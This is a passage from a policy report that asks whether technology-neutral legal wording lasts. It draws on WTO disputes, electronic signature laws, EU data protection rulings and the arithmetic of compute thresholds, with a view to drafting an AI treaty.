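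The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from the organisation's panels, rejected these arguments in December 2009. Dictionary definitions supported both sides, so the Appellate Body looked at the rest of the schedule. A neighbouring entry covered videos and "entertainment software", which companies can deliver electronically. Another part of the schedule already covered the distribution of physical goods, so China would hardly have needed a separate entry for CDs alone. GATS itself refers to the "distribution" of services, which are intangible. China could have limited its commitment to physical media in the schedule, but did not.

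The Appellate Body thought the words' 2001 meanings would have led to the same result. It also found the words "sufficiently generic that what they apply to may change over time", and noted that WTO members had joined for an indefinite period. It added that if each commitment kept the meaning it had when it was made, two countries with identical wording could have different duties depending on when they joined. An AI treaty would face the same difficulty if some states signed it ten years after others.

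The Appellate Body saw no ambiguity left to resolve in China's favour. A schedule is part of a treaty, so interpreters look for the common intention of all the parties, and China's own intention did not settle the matter. The WTO's members adopted the ruling on 19 January 2010, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WTO Adopts Appellate Body Report On US China Film Distribution Dispute* (2010).

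The panel that first heard the dispute found that online music was already technically possible and on sale before China's schedule took effect. The case therefore did not test whether old treaty words can cover technology invented later, although people often cite it as proof that they can. For the same reason, the Appellate Body's remarks about changing meaning were not essential to its decision, but they show how it would probably have treated a later invention.

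### Bound to a promise it denied making

The United States had lost a similar argument. Its own schedule took effect in 1995, when internet gambling barely existed, and opened the market for "other recreational services (except sporting)". Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state with an online gambling industry, complained that American laws shut its companies out. The United States answered that it had never agreed to open its gambling market.

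In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body held that the United States' commitment on recreational services covered gambling. The ordinary meaning of the words did not settle the question, so it turned to a classification list and guidelines that negotiators had used to write their schedules of commitments. These placed gambling under recreational services. Public Citizen, an American campaign group critical of the WTO, objects that this reading bound the United States even if it had not intended to make the commitment.

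The panel in that case also said that a promise to open a market covers every means of delivery unless the schedule limits it. The United States later relied on this in the online music case. A government may lose one dispute because of a neutral reading and win a later one with the same reading, which gives governments some reason to accept the system as a whole.

They may still not comply. The United States kept its restrictions and, as ASIL's *The WTO Gambling Dispute* explains, decided in 2007 to withdraw the commitment through a GATS procedure. The WTO allowed Antigua to stop protecting American intellectual property worth $21 million a year, but Antigua had still not done so by June 2014, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Bark But No Bite* (2014). The tribunal had settled what the words meant, but Antigua was too small to make the United States comply.

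### Treaties without a compulsory tribunal

General wording lasted in all three international cases, but only because an outside body had the authority to decide what it covered. Costa Rica could sue Nicaragua because both countries had accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction in advance. WTO members accept the organisation's dispute procedure when they join, so neither China nor the United States could refuse to take part. Without those rulings, Nicaragua, China and the United States would each have kept the narrower reading, for which each had a reasonable argument.

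China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, are unlikely to accept such a tribunal for a security treaty. China does not accept the ICJ's general jurisdiction, and the United States ended its acceptance in the 1980s after Nicaragua sued it. Even an existing tribunal can stop working. The WTO's Appellate Body could no longer hear appeals from December 2019, after the United States had blocked new appointments.

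The Vienna Convention's rules still apply without a court, and the ICJ noted that parties may need to work out a treaty's meaning themselves in order to comply in good faith. But each government then interprets its own duties, as happened with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 between the United States and the Soviet Union. The treaty banned the development and testing of missile defences in space. It defined a missile defence system by its function, describing it as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. In 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted to develop laser defences, announced that the ban covered only the kinds of technology that existed in 1972. On this view the treaty restricted the deployment of newer systems but not their development or testing. The Soviet Union and leading American senators disagreed, and no tribunal could settle the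 dispute. Congress limited spending to tests that the stricter reading allowed, and the Clinton administration formally returned to that reading in 1993. The general wording thus held for a while, but mainly because of American domestic politics. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

Parties can more easily agree on how a treaty applies to new technology when none of them openly wants an exception. The Biological Weapons Convention, also from 1972, has no compulsory tribunal either, but at a 1986 review conference its parties agreed that it covered artificially created agents as well as natural ones. Such an agreement counts in interpreting the treaty under Article 31, even if the treaty gives the conference no power to make binding decisions. The Council of Europe's Conference of the Parties could update the meaning of "AI system" in the same way. This works only while the parties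 agree, and they are least likely to agree about a technology that gives one of them an advantage.

Drafters can reduce the need for a tribunal by settling some questions in the text. The Biological Weapons Convention covers agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", which made the 1986 agreement much easier to reach. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans developing superintelligence "by any means", which would similarly prevent a government from arguing that a new method was exempt, though the government could still deny that its system was a superintelligence.

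## Does general wording last? Electronic signature laws

In the 1990s, legislators in many countries had to deal with laws that required signed documents but often left it unclear whether an electronic message could count as signed. Utah and Germany passed laws about one technique, the digital signature. The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts commercial law for states to adopt, wrote general tests that any technique could meet. The European Union combined the two approaches. Few other episodes allow such a direct comparison of specific and neutral wording.

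### How a digital signature works

An electronic signature is any electronic method that does the job of a handwritten signature, such as a typed name, a PIN or a click on an "OK" button. A digital signature is one kind of electronic signature that uses public-key cryptography, which dates from 1976.

A digital signature uses two mathematically linked keys, one that the signer keeps private and one that the signer publishes. Software condenses the document into a short code and encrypts that code with the private key to produce the signature. The recipient decrypts the signature with the public key and compares the result with a new code computed from the document. If the two match, whoever holds the private key signed exactly that document.

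A forger could still publish a key under somebody else's name, as Biddle (1996) explains in *Misplaced Priorities*, an article on Utah's law. A company called a certification authority therefore checks the signer's identity and issues a certificate linking the signer to the public key. It must also revoke the certificate if someone steals the private key.

### Utah's law for an industry that never arrived

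The Utah Digital Signature Act, signed in March 1995, was the first comprehensive law on digital signatures. It gave legal force to those backed by a licensed certification authority. To get a licence, an authority had to post a financial guarantee, employ qualified staff and use a "trustworthy system". It also had to pass an annual audit. A state agency was to license the authorities and certify their keys. One of the Act's stated purposes was to implement X.509, a technical standard for certificates. The Act did not outlaw other signing methods, but people who used them had to rely on other law.

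Utah changed some of the law's details after only a year. The 1995 version allowed only lawyers, financial institutions, title and escrow companies and certain public bodies to obtain licences, and it let the state agency approve the cryptographic systems that licensed authorities used. In 1996 legislators removed the restriction on who could apply and reduced the agency's role to reviewing software and publishing reports. By then more than ten other states were developing digital signature laws, and many looked to Utah's as a model.

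Biddle's main criticism was of how the Act assigned liability. A consumer who carelessly let a thief obtain a private key faced potentially unlimited losses, while the Act in effect capped what a certification authority had to pay. Credit cards were much safer for shoppers, because American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50.

Hardly anyone used digital signatures to make contracts. Winn (2001), in *The Emperor's New Clothes*, estimated that internet contracts relying on certificates were "trivially small in number, if not actually zero". Winn cites a report that VeriSign, a leading supplier, had installed more than 25,000 certificates for servers at financial institutions since 1998, but only about 345 for clients, the users connecting to those servers. Institutions were therefore already using the technology widely, but to prove to visitors that their websites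 were genuine.

Utah's legislators retreated from their digital signature law in stages. In *An Act Relating to Digital Signatures* (2000), they made it optional, rather than mandatory, for the state agency to act as a certification authority. That year they also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a technology-neutral model law that lets parties choose their own method of signing. It coexisted with the digital signature law for six years. Phil Windley, a former chief information officer of Utah, wrote in *Erasing the Digital Signature Law* (2005) that the older law was "not being used". He thought the state could have made digital signatures work by issuing one with every driving licence.

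The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 20* gives no reasons for the repeal. It repealed the whole Digital Signature Act and referred notaries to the general definition of an electronic signature elsewhere in Utah law. The governor signed it on 10 March 2006, and it took effect on 1 May, according to the National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20*.

### Germany's licences and tested equipment

Germany's *Digital Signature Act* (1997) was stricter. It defined a digital signature as a seal made with a private key and checked with a certified public key. Certification authorities needed a government licence, and a recognised body had to test and approve the equipment. In their study of the new system, *Durch Sicherungsinfrastruktur zur Vertrauenskultur* (1998), Hillebrand and Büllingen observed that it aimed at maximum security but required a lot of resources.

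The Act gave users little in return, because it set out when a digital signature counted as secure but did not make one legally equal to a handwritten signature. The government left that to a separate bill in 2000, so for three years a business could pay for the approved equipment and still not know whether a court would accept the result as a signature.

The Act was in force for less than four years, which gave a market little time to develop. Strothmann reported that its replacement took effect on 22 May 2001. In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über Rahmenbedingungen für elektronische Signaturen* (2000), the government cited a new EU directive and its own evaluation of the old Act as reasons for the change. The directive barred member states from requiring certification authorities to get permission before starting work, so Germany had to drop its compulsory licence. The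 new law offered voluntary accreditation and made certification authorities liable for their mistakes, with cover of at least 500,000 Deutschmarks per incident. Kuner (2000), in *Proposed Amendments to the German Digital Signature Law*, noted that the new law kept the basic concept of a high-security system built on public keys.

Public-key cryptography, the technology that Utah and Germany named in their laws, has lasted. It now protects most websites, and the EU's most secure signatures still depend on it. The laws failed because Utah and Germany wrote them around a use for the technology that few people wanted and an industry that did not yet exist.

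### The functional equivalence test

UNCITRAL based its rules on the purpose of a signature. Its Model Law on Electronic Commerce (1996) is a template that legislatures can copy, in whole or in part, without joining a treaty. It accepts any method that identifies the signer and shows the signer's approval of the message, provided the method is reliable enough for the circumstances. The Model Law on Electronic Signatures (2001) keeps this test but adds detail. It presumes a method is reliable if, for example, the signer alone controls the means of signing and any later change to the signature can be detected. Public-key signatures fit that description well, although the text does not name them.

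The UN Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts (2005) made the general test binding treaty law. The United Nations (2007) published it with an explanatory note by UNCITRAL's secretariat. According to the note, a list of electronic equivalents for each kind of paper signature would have given users legal certainty, but the drafters rejected it because it risked tying the Convention to "a given state of technical development".

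Suppose a company in Singapore emails a coffee exporter in Honduras to accept an offer, and the law that governs the contract requires a signature. The Convention does not itself require one, but because the governing law does, three further questions arise under Article 9(3). The table gives the answers for an email that ends with the typed name "Mei Tan, purchasing director" and for one with a cryptographic signature.

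| Question | Typed name | Cryptographic signature |
|---|---|---|
| Does the method identify the party? | Yes, though anyone could have typed it | Yes, if a certificate links the key to Tan |
| Does it show the party's intention about the content? | Yes, because the name stands below the words "we accept" | Yes if Tan chose to sign the contract, but perhaps not if the email program signs every message automatically |
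| Is it reliable enough, or does other evidence prove that it did both jobs? | It depends on the deal and the evidence | Almost certainly, unless someone stole the key |

Intent to sign can be harder to establish with a digital signature than with a less advanced method. According to the European Commission, businesses mostly used digital signatures to show that a message was authentic and unaltered, without intending to sign in the traditional sense. A functional test can distinguish this use from signing, but a law that defines a signature by its cryptography may treat both as signatures.

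Passing the test satisfies only the signature requirement. Other law governs whether the contract is valid in other respects, such as whether Tan had authority to buy the coffee.

English courts have reached similar results with much older words. The Statute of Frauds of 1677 requires a guarantee to be in writing and "signed". In 2012 the Court of Appeal held that a broker's name at the end of an email met the signature requirement. An English judge had earlier held that an email address inserted automatically by software was not a signature, because it did not show an intention to sign. Courts have thus been able to keep applying the word "signed" for more than three centuries.

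### "As reliable as appropriate"

The 1996 Model Law requires a method "as reliable as was appropriate" for the purpose of the message. The drafters wanted to stop courts from insisting on expensive security when the parties had agreed on something simpler. But people cannot tell from this phrase in advance which methods are reliable enough. The explanatory note to the 2005 Convention lists 14 factors that may matter, including the value of the transaction, the parties' equipment, trade customs, the cost of alternatives, insurance and, last, "any other relevant factor".

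A dishonest party could exploit this uncertainty. Suppose coffee prices fall by a third after Tan's email, and the Singaporean company wants to get out of the deal. It admits that Tan sent the email and meant to accept, but argues that a typed name was not reliable enough to count as a signature on a $2 million contract. Under the 1996 wording, a court might have to agree.

Article 9(3) of the Convention closes this loophole by offering two ways to satisfy the test. Either the method was "as reliable as appropriate", or the evidence proves that it did in fact identify the party and indicate the party's intention. The Honduran exporter could therefore win by producing earlier emails, a record of a phone call and the company's own admission, however insecure the typed name was in principle.

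The drafters also replaced "approval" with "intention", because a notary or a witness often signs a document without approving its contents. UNCITRAL had to correct its neutral test twice within nine years, both times because of a mistaken assumption about signatures rather than a new technology. Countries that had copied the 1996 text kept the flaws unless they changed their own laws.

The cure mainly helps after a dispute has begun. A company choosing a signing method still can't be certain that a court will find the method reliable, though it can keep records in case it has to prove who signed. In Kaplow's terms, Article 9(3) remains a standard, because an adjudicator decides what it requires only after the parties have acted. The presumption in the 2001 Model Law gives more certainty in advance, but only to those who use the more demanding methods.

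### A widely copied template and a little-used treaty

When the Convention was new, Chong and Chao (2006) called it "a new global standard" in *United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts*. It came into force in 2013, after three ratifications, and had only about 20 parties by the mid-2020s, including Singapore and Russia but not the United States or any large EU country. By contrast, UNCITRAL counts more than 80 states with laws based on or influenced by the 1996 Model Law, though this count is generous because it can include states that borrowed only part of the text. In *The United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications*, Castellani also describes the Model Law as highly successful, but wrote as a legal officer at UNCITRAL.

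The low number of parties is weak evidence about the Convention's wording, because a country whose own law already accepts electronic signatures gains less from joining. But the contrast weakens the idea that neutral wording alone attracts states to a treaty. Many governments were willing to use the general test while they remained free to alter it.

### Two tiers in one directive

The EU's Directive 1999/93/EC tried to provide both flexibility and certainty. The European Commission's *Report on the operation of Directive 1999/93/EC* (2006) describes three kinds of signature:

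- **Simple:** any electronic data that serves to authenticate other data, such as a name at the end of an email.
- **Advanced:** a signature that is linked to one signer, identifies that person, remains under the person's sole control and reveals later changes to the document.
- **Qualified:** an advanced signature that also has a certificate meeting detailed requirements and comes from a secure device.

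Electronic signatures had two levels of legal effect. A qualified signature had the same effect as a handwritten one, and a court could not reject any other kind merely because it was electronic. Someone using a simple signature might have to prove more but could choose almost any method. The definition of an advanced signature named no technology, but the Commission acknowledged that in practice it referred mainly to public-key systems.

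By 2006 all 25 member states had put the directive's general principles into national law. The Commission considered the legal aims largely fulfilled, but people used qualified signatures "much less than expected". They used simpler methods far more. Most online banks, for example, relied on one-time passwords, which the Commission placed in the simple tier.

The Commission gave several reasons for the slow uptake of the higher tier:

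- **Incentives.** This was the main reason. A bank that paid for a customer's signature card had little to gain if the customer also used it at other companies, and it worried about liability if something went wrong there.
- **Interoperability.** Many certificates worked with only one application, which left "isolated" islands of users.
- **Cost.** Smart cards and card readers were expensive to distribute.
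- **Archiving.** Some documents had to remain readable and verifiable for more than 30 years.

The Commission saw no clear need to revise the directive. Kelm's synopsis of a study for the Commission, *On the implementation of the 1999 European Directive on electronic signatures*, likewise recommended practical steps, such as making products work together and coordinating national supervision.

### Keys that leave the signer's pocket

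In 2014 the EU replaced the directive with a regulation known as eIDAS. It kept the tiers and the special status of qualified signatures, and required member states to recognise each other's qualified signatures. It also introduced electronic seals. As the industry association Bitkom (2023) explains, companies and public authorities can use these seals, whereas German law had previously reserved qualified signatures for individuals.

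Remote signing also made signing more convenient. A certification company keeps the private key on its own secure equipment, and the customer authorises each signature, for instance by phone, without needing a smart card or reader. Germany's 1997 Act would have prohibited this later solution to the cost problem, because it did not allow certification authorities to store private keys. That rule made sense when the alternative was for signers to carry the key on a card.

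The directive's more neutral wording also fitted remote signing badly. It required means of signing that the signer "can maintain under his sole control", which suggests an object the signer keeps. eIDAS requires only that the signer can, "with a high level of confidence", use the key under his sole control. Legislators kept the definition usable by changing a few words, which was much easier than rebuilding a licensing system.

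A 2024 amendment deals with cost more directly by requiring member states to offer people a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, including free qualified signatures for personal use. If use of qualified signatures then rises sharply, that will suggest that price and inconvenience had limited their use more than the legal definition, which has hardly changed.

### How much was due to the wording?

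The technology-neutral laws have lasted longer. Utah repealed its Act after 11 years and Germany replaced its first law after less than four, while the 1996 Model Law and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act still shape national and state law. However, Utah and Germany were trying to create a system that strangers could trust, and UNCITRAL only wanted to remove a legal obstacle. A law that accepts whatever people already do can hardly go unused. The Model Law's survival shows that it did not hinder people, but not how many contracts it made possible, since many contracts in most countries need no signature.

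The EU directive is the best evidence that naming a technology did not cause the low use. The rules for its higher tier, qualified signatures, named no technology, yet these signatures were little used, as were those under laws that did name one. Simple and qualified signatures shared the same legislators, courts and internet, so general conditions cannot explain why simple signatures were used so much more. Cost, weak incentives and poor interoperability are better explanations.

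The wording also mattered, because some of those costs came from legal requirements for licences, audits, tested equipment and secure devices. A less detailed law might have let suppliers provide nearly the same security more cheaply. The evidence is not enough to separate this effect from that of weak demand, because legislators set the most detailed requirements for the kind of signature that was the most expensive to provide anyway.

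Koops, who used electronic signatures as a test case, recommended mixing abstract and concrete rules and evaluating them periodically. Germany's experience supports periodic evaluation. The government reviewed its Act in 1999, two years after it took effect, and used the results in the new law. A treaty would need its own procedure for acting on such a review.

### Willing buyers and rival states

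Signature law helps people do something they want to do. The Singaporean buyer and the Honduran exporter both benefit if the law recognises their deal. They can agree on a signing method in advance, and Article 3 of the Convention lets them exclude its rules. If a court misjudges what was "appropriate", one company loses money. These conditions make a vague test tolerable. Few of them would hold for an AI treaty, because its purpose is to stop states from doing something they may secretly want to do.

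The solution in Article 9(3) also depends on access to evidence. The exporter can prove who signed because both sides have copies of the emails. If an AI treaty judged a government by what it had "in fact" done, most of the evidence would be in that government's own data centres.

Utah's aim of letting strangers trust each other was closer to what rival states need, and Winn found one case in which certificates did work for a similar purpose. American electricity companies used them to identify who was entitled to reserve capacity on transmission lines. A federal regulator had set up the system and could shut out companies that didn't follow its procedures. The companies accepted a specific technology because they had a lot to lose. States might accept specific equipment for monitoring AI chips for the same reason, but no regulator has that power over the United States or China, so each would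 have to make its own restraint depend on the other's cooperation.

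## Does general wording last? Data protection law

Data protection law limits what governments and companies may do with information about people. It is a harder test of general wording than signature law, because it restrains organisations that often don't want to comply. Its main terms also date from the era of mainframes, the large central computers that ran payrolls and benefit records. Lawyers now apply those terms to phones, credit scores and language models.

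### A treaty about files

The Council of Europe opened its treaty on personal data, Convention 108, for signature in January 1981. The Council's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981) gives a good idea of the computing its drafters knew. It mentions social security records, medical files, and data stored on punched cards and magnetic tape.

The drafters chose a "fairly general definition" of automatic processing because the technology was developing rapidly. They also dropped "electronic data bank", a term the Council had used in resolutions of 1973 and 1974, because by 1981 specialists used "data bank" more narrowly, for data that several users could access. They replaced it with "automated data file", which meant any set of data undergoing automatic processing, even if its parts were in different places and joined by computer links.

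That definition was broad, but the treaty attached its duties to a "controller of the file", who decided what the file was for, which data it contained and what to do with them. This suits a tax office with its own computer better than a hospital that keeps patient records on a platform that another company runs and several clinics share. In 2010 the Council of Europe received an expert review of such problems, Dinant, de Terwangne and colleagues' *Report on the lacunae of the Convention for the protection of individuals*. It found that two or three bodies might in practice share the controller's role, which the treaty did not provide for.

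A protocol of 2018 rewrote several of these terms:

| 1981 | Assumption about computing | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| "Automated data file" | Information sits in distinct collections | The protocol drops the term and regulates data processing |
| "Controller of the file" | One body decides everything about a file | "Controller", which can be several bodies, with a separate term for companies that process data on a controller's behalf |
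| "Automatic processing", which leaves out collection | People gather information first and computers work on it later | Processing starts with collection |
| "Identifiable" individual | Identifying somebody from data is either easy or very difficult | Same word, with a new explanation |

Some of these gaps were smaller than they looked. Dinant and colleagues pointed out that a computer gathering data from the internet also stores them, at least in its working memory, and the treaty already covered storage. The European Court of Human Rights had also treated the collection of information as an interference with private life, so lawyers had an argument for protection even where the treaty did not provide it.

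The meaning of "identifiable" changed the most, although the protocol left the definition of personal data as it was. The 1981 report says the word covers a person who can be "easily identified", and excludes identification by very sophisticated methods. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Protocol amending the Convention* (2018) says a person is identifiable unless identification would take unreasonable time, effort or resources, and that technology may change what is unreasonable. Singling somebody out, for example through a phone or an IP address, is also enough, even without learning the person's name. If an advertising company recognises a phone by its serial number but doesn't know who owns it, the company could argue under the 1981 explanation that the treaty did not protect the owner, but that argument would almost certainly fail under the 2018 explanation.

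The drafters thus widened the treaty by rewriting the commentary on a word. They also gave the new commentary more weight. The 1981 report states that it is not an authoritative interpretation, whereas the 2018 report, which the Council's ministers endorsed, states that it is part of the context for interpreting the treaty under the Vienna Convention.

Dinant and colleagues had doubted that the concepts of "personal data" and "controller" were worth keeping, because they thought both had become too vague and too narrow. They also thought the risks created by using data mattered more than whether the data counted as personal. The Council still kept both concepts, and it wanted to preserve the treaty's "technologically neutral nature".

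The protocol gives people a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision that significantly affects them without having their views considered, and a right to know the reasoning behind such processing. A court could hardly have derived these rights from the term "automated data file", even by reading it very broadly. General wording can extend existing duties to new technology, but treaties may need new duties to address new kinds of harm.

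### Four ratifications short

The protocol has moved slowly. The treaty's consultative committee adopted its first proposals in November 2012, and the Council's ministers adopted the final text in May 2018. The protocol was to enter into force once every party to Convention 108 had accepted it. In the likely event that some had not done so after five years, 38 acceptances would bring it into force among the states that had accepted.

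Moldova became the 34th state to ratify the protocol on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* still listed 34 ratifications that July. The protocol therefore does not appear to be in force in December 2026, eight years after it opened for signature. Bulgaria, Cyprus, Estonia, Lithuania and Norway have declared that they will apply it provisionally. For most other parties, the binding treaty is still the original convention, which refers to files.

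The delay has done limited damage, because most of the parties are European states with newer laws. The European Union passed a data protection directive in 1995 and replaced it with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. An AI treaty could not count on newer domestic laws in the same way, because the governments that most need restraining are the least likely to pass stricter laws while the treaty is out of date.

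### When a score becomes a decision

Recital 15 of the GDPR, part of the preamble that explains its articles, states that protection "should be technologically neutral and should not depend on the techniques used". It cites the risk of circumvention. Companies could avoid a law that named a specific technique by using another.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The 1995 directive had a very similar rule, and neither law defines "decision".

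SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the resulting scores to banks and other businesses. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

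SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because the lender chose whether to grant the loan. That fits the ordinary meaning of "decision" well enough. The administrative court in Wiesbaden, which heard OQ's case, doubted the argument because it would have left OQ unable to get an explanation from anyone. Only the lender would have had to explain the logic behind the decision, and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA did know, but would have had no duty to explain.

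The EU court agreed that this would leave a gap. It also relied on the finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", as the law firm TLT reports in *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

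OQ, a borrower, complained to the Hessian data protection authority in October 2018. The authority rejected the complaint in June 2020. The Wiesbaden court referred the question to the EU Court of Justice in October 2021, and the Court ruled in December 2023, just over five years after the complaint. The ruling was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), although legislators had written most of the article's wording 28 years earlier.

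The Wiesbaden court still had to decide whether German law validly authorised the scoring. The ruling also left unclear when a company "draws strongly" on a score. A bank that rejects everyone below a fixed score does, and a bank that treats the score as one of ten factors probably does not. The answer is less clear if a clerk may overrule the score but rarely does. In *Who is making the automated decisions*, written for its clients, the law firm Bristows hoped that regulators would explain what the phrase means in practice. In 2025, in a related Austrian case about a mobile phone contract, the EU court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach a score, and that a company claiming trade secrecy must let an authority or court weigh the claim.

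The courts looked at the score's effect on the borrower, which is roughly the functional equivalence that Craig describes in copyright. An AI treaty that reserved certain decisions for humans would need someone to look at a system's practical effect in the same way, because an officer who approves every target a system proposes is formally making the decision, even if the system is making it in practice.

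### Personal data in a language model

Developers train language models on vast amounts of text, much of it about real people. The finished model is a file of numbers and contains no list of names or addresses. Yet some models can reproduce passages from their training data when a user enters certain prompts.

The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Its preamble adds that one must consider all the means people are reasonably likely to use to identify somebody. Whether an AI model contains personal data under this definition matters in practice. Suppose a model has learned a woman's home address from an old web page. If the model contains personal data, she may be able to make the developer remove the address from the model itself, and anyone who downloads a copy must have a legal basis for holding her data. If it does not,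 the law still applies to the training and to any answer that reveals the address, but the developer might only need to filter the model's answers.

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that language models do not store personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and turns the relations between them into parameters, so in its view no single parameter carries information about an identifiable person. The opposing argument is that if someone can extract a person's address from a model with ordinary effort, the model must contain it in some form. On this view, the format shouldn't matter under a technology-neutral law, since a compressed photograph is also stored as numbers.

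Ireland's authority, which supervises many of the large technology companies, asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion in September 2024. The board, made up mainly of the national authorities, adopted Opinion 28/2024 that December and took neither side completely. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must examine each case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that somebody could extract personal data about the people in its training data is insignificant, and so is the likelihood that users could obtain such data through their questions, on purpose or by accident. The developer must keep documents that show this.

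The answer came two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was quick compared with SCHUFA, but it is an opinion of regulators and a court may later disagree. The opinion also gives developers a capability test whose result can change. If researchers found a better extraction method, a model that had counted as anonymous would then contain personal data, even though nobody had changed its parameters. The wording remains usable because its answers can change in this way, which means that nobody can rely on them permanently. The Council of Europe's 2018 report accepts the same consequence for anonymous data generally and recommends re-evaluating safeguards regularly as technology develops.

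### The cookie rule

Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, passed in 2002, regulates storing information on a user's "terminal equipment", such as a computer or phone, and accessing information already there. The article doesn't mention cookies, the small files that websites place on a device to recognise it later, but they were its best-known target. At first websites had to inform users and let them refuse. In 2009 legislators required consent instead, except where the storage or access is technically needed to transmit a message or strictly necessary for a service the user has requested.

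The neutral wording had the advantage of covering more than browser cookies. Dinant and colleagues described how Flash, a program for playing animations, kept its own cookies, which a browser's cookie settings did not block. A rule about browser cookies would have missed these, but Article 5(3) covered them because they also stored information on the device. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board applied the same wording to tracking links and to tiny invisible images in emails.

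The drafters said in the preamble that they were worried about spyware and hidden identifiers, and that cookies could be a legitimate and useful tool. But their rule applies to storing or reading information on a user's device, whether or not harm follows. A museum that uses a cookie only to count visitors to its own website generally has to ask for consent, just like an advertising network that tracks people across thousands of sites. A shop can keep records on its own servers of much of what logged-in customers do, and the GDPR applies to those records but the cookie rule does not. The rule led websites to adopt consent banners, and many people click "accept" to make the banner go away, which is poor evidence of consent.

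Technology-neutral wording can thus still tie a duty to a poor proxy for harm. A compute limit has the same defect when it stops a harmless weather model. Article 5(3) has had this defect for more than twenty years, and flexible interpretation hasn't removed it. Regulators have mostly interpreted the rule as covering more techniques, and they can't add an exception for harmless counting to the text.

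In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to change the law through its Digital Omnibus, a package separate from the one that amended the AI Act. Where the information on a device is personal data, the rule would move into the GDPR, and some low-risk uses, such as a website counting its own audience, would no longer need consent. Websites would also have to respect choices that people set once in their browsers. The campaign group EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus* (March 2026) that the provisions on access to devices were still unresolved.

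### An argument over who defines the words

The same package would have changed the definition of personal data. Under the Commission's version, information would not be personal for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person it concerns, even if somebody else could. The law firm Arendt, in *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, connects this to a 2025 ruling of the EU court. An EU agency had sent the consultancy Deloitte comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, with codes instead of names. The court held that such data are not necessarily personal for a recipient who cannot reasonably identify anyone. The Commission also wanted the power to specify when coded data stop being personal, which is a form of layered drafting.

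The member states' governments resisted. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* describes a draft dated 20 February 2026 that removed the new definition. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this and noted that the draft also dropped the Commission's new power and its changes to Article 22. France's comments, in the Council of the European Union's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), praised the draft for keeping both the present definition and the EU court's latest interpretation of it. The member states were still revising the text in late May, and the European Parliament would also have to agree.

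Businesses that dislike the regulators' readings see this as the wrong outcome. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised the governments for shortening the articles, lengthening the preamble and giving more interpretive power to regulators whose "maximalist readings" had made reform necessary. Whatever one thinks of those readings, the GDPR does stay current this way, and terms such as "personal data" and "decision" have lasted because authorities and courts keep interpreting what they cover.

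The arrangement needs many institutions and procedures. Every EU member state must have an independent data protection authority, anyone may complain to it without charge, and national courts can refer questions to the EU Court of Justice, whose answers bind them all. One person who was refused a loan was able to start this process. Convention 108 provides little of this. States must put its principles into their own law, and individuals cannot derive rights directly from the treaty. Its committee is only consultative. The 2018 protocol would give the committee power to assess whether each party's law complies, as the Council of Europe's *The modernised Convention 108* explains, but the protocol still needs the same four ratifications before that can happen. AI treaty drafters who choose general wording would do better to use the original text to create the body that interprets it, since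 an amendment to add that body later may never take effect.

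## How quickly do compute figures and model categories go out of date?

A compute threshold stays fixed while training methods improve and companies buy more chips. Courts can interpret the word "decision" to include a credit score, but they cannot reinterpret 10^24 as 10^23. The threshold may become too high if dangerous models come to need less compute, so that the rule misses them. It may also become too low if ordinary models grow past it, so that the rule catches products nobody is worried about. The same threshold can have both problems at once.

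### The arithmetic of a falling requirement

Better training methods and better data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. If efficiency improves g-fold every year, what took F FLOP takes

F / g^t

after t years. The time until the requirement falls to a lower amount L is therefore log(F/L) ÷ log g.

The MIRI draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP and allows training below 10^22 FLOP without a report. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of 3 each year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today will take 10^22 FLOP after about 4.2 years. If it falls by a factor of 60 each year, the same drop will take about 1.1 years. After that, anyone with the largest permitted cluster of undeclared chips could train such a model in about a week without telling the inspectors.

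That alone would not be a disaster, because Scher and colleagues set the ban at a level they did not expect to be dangerous. It matters more when a dangerous model could first be trained with less compute than the ban's threshold. Suppose such a model would take 10^27 FLOP today. The requirement would fall to 10^24 FLOP after 6.3 years at the slower rate and 1.7 years at the faster one. Each factor of ten in the safety margin adds 2.1 years if g is 3, but just under seven months if g is 60.

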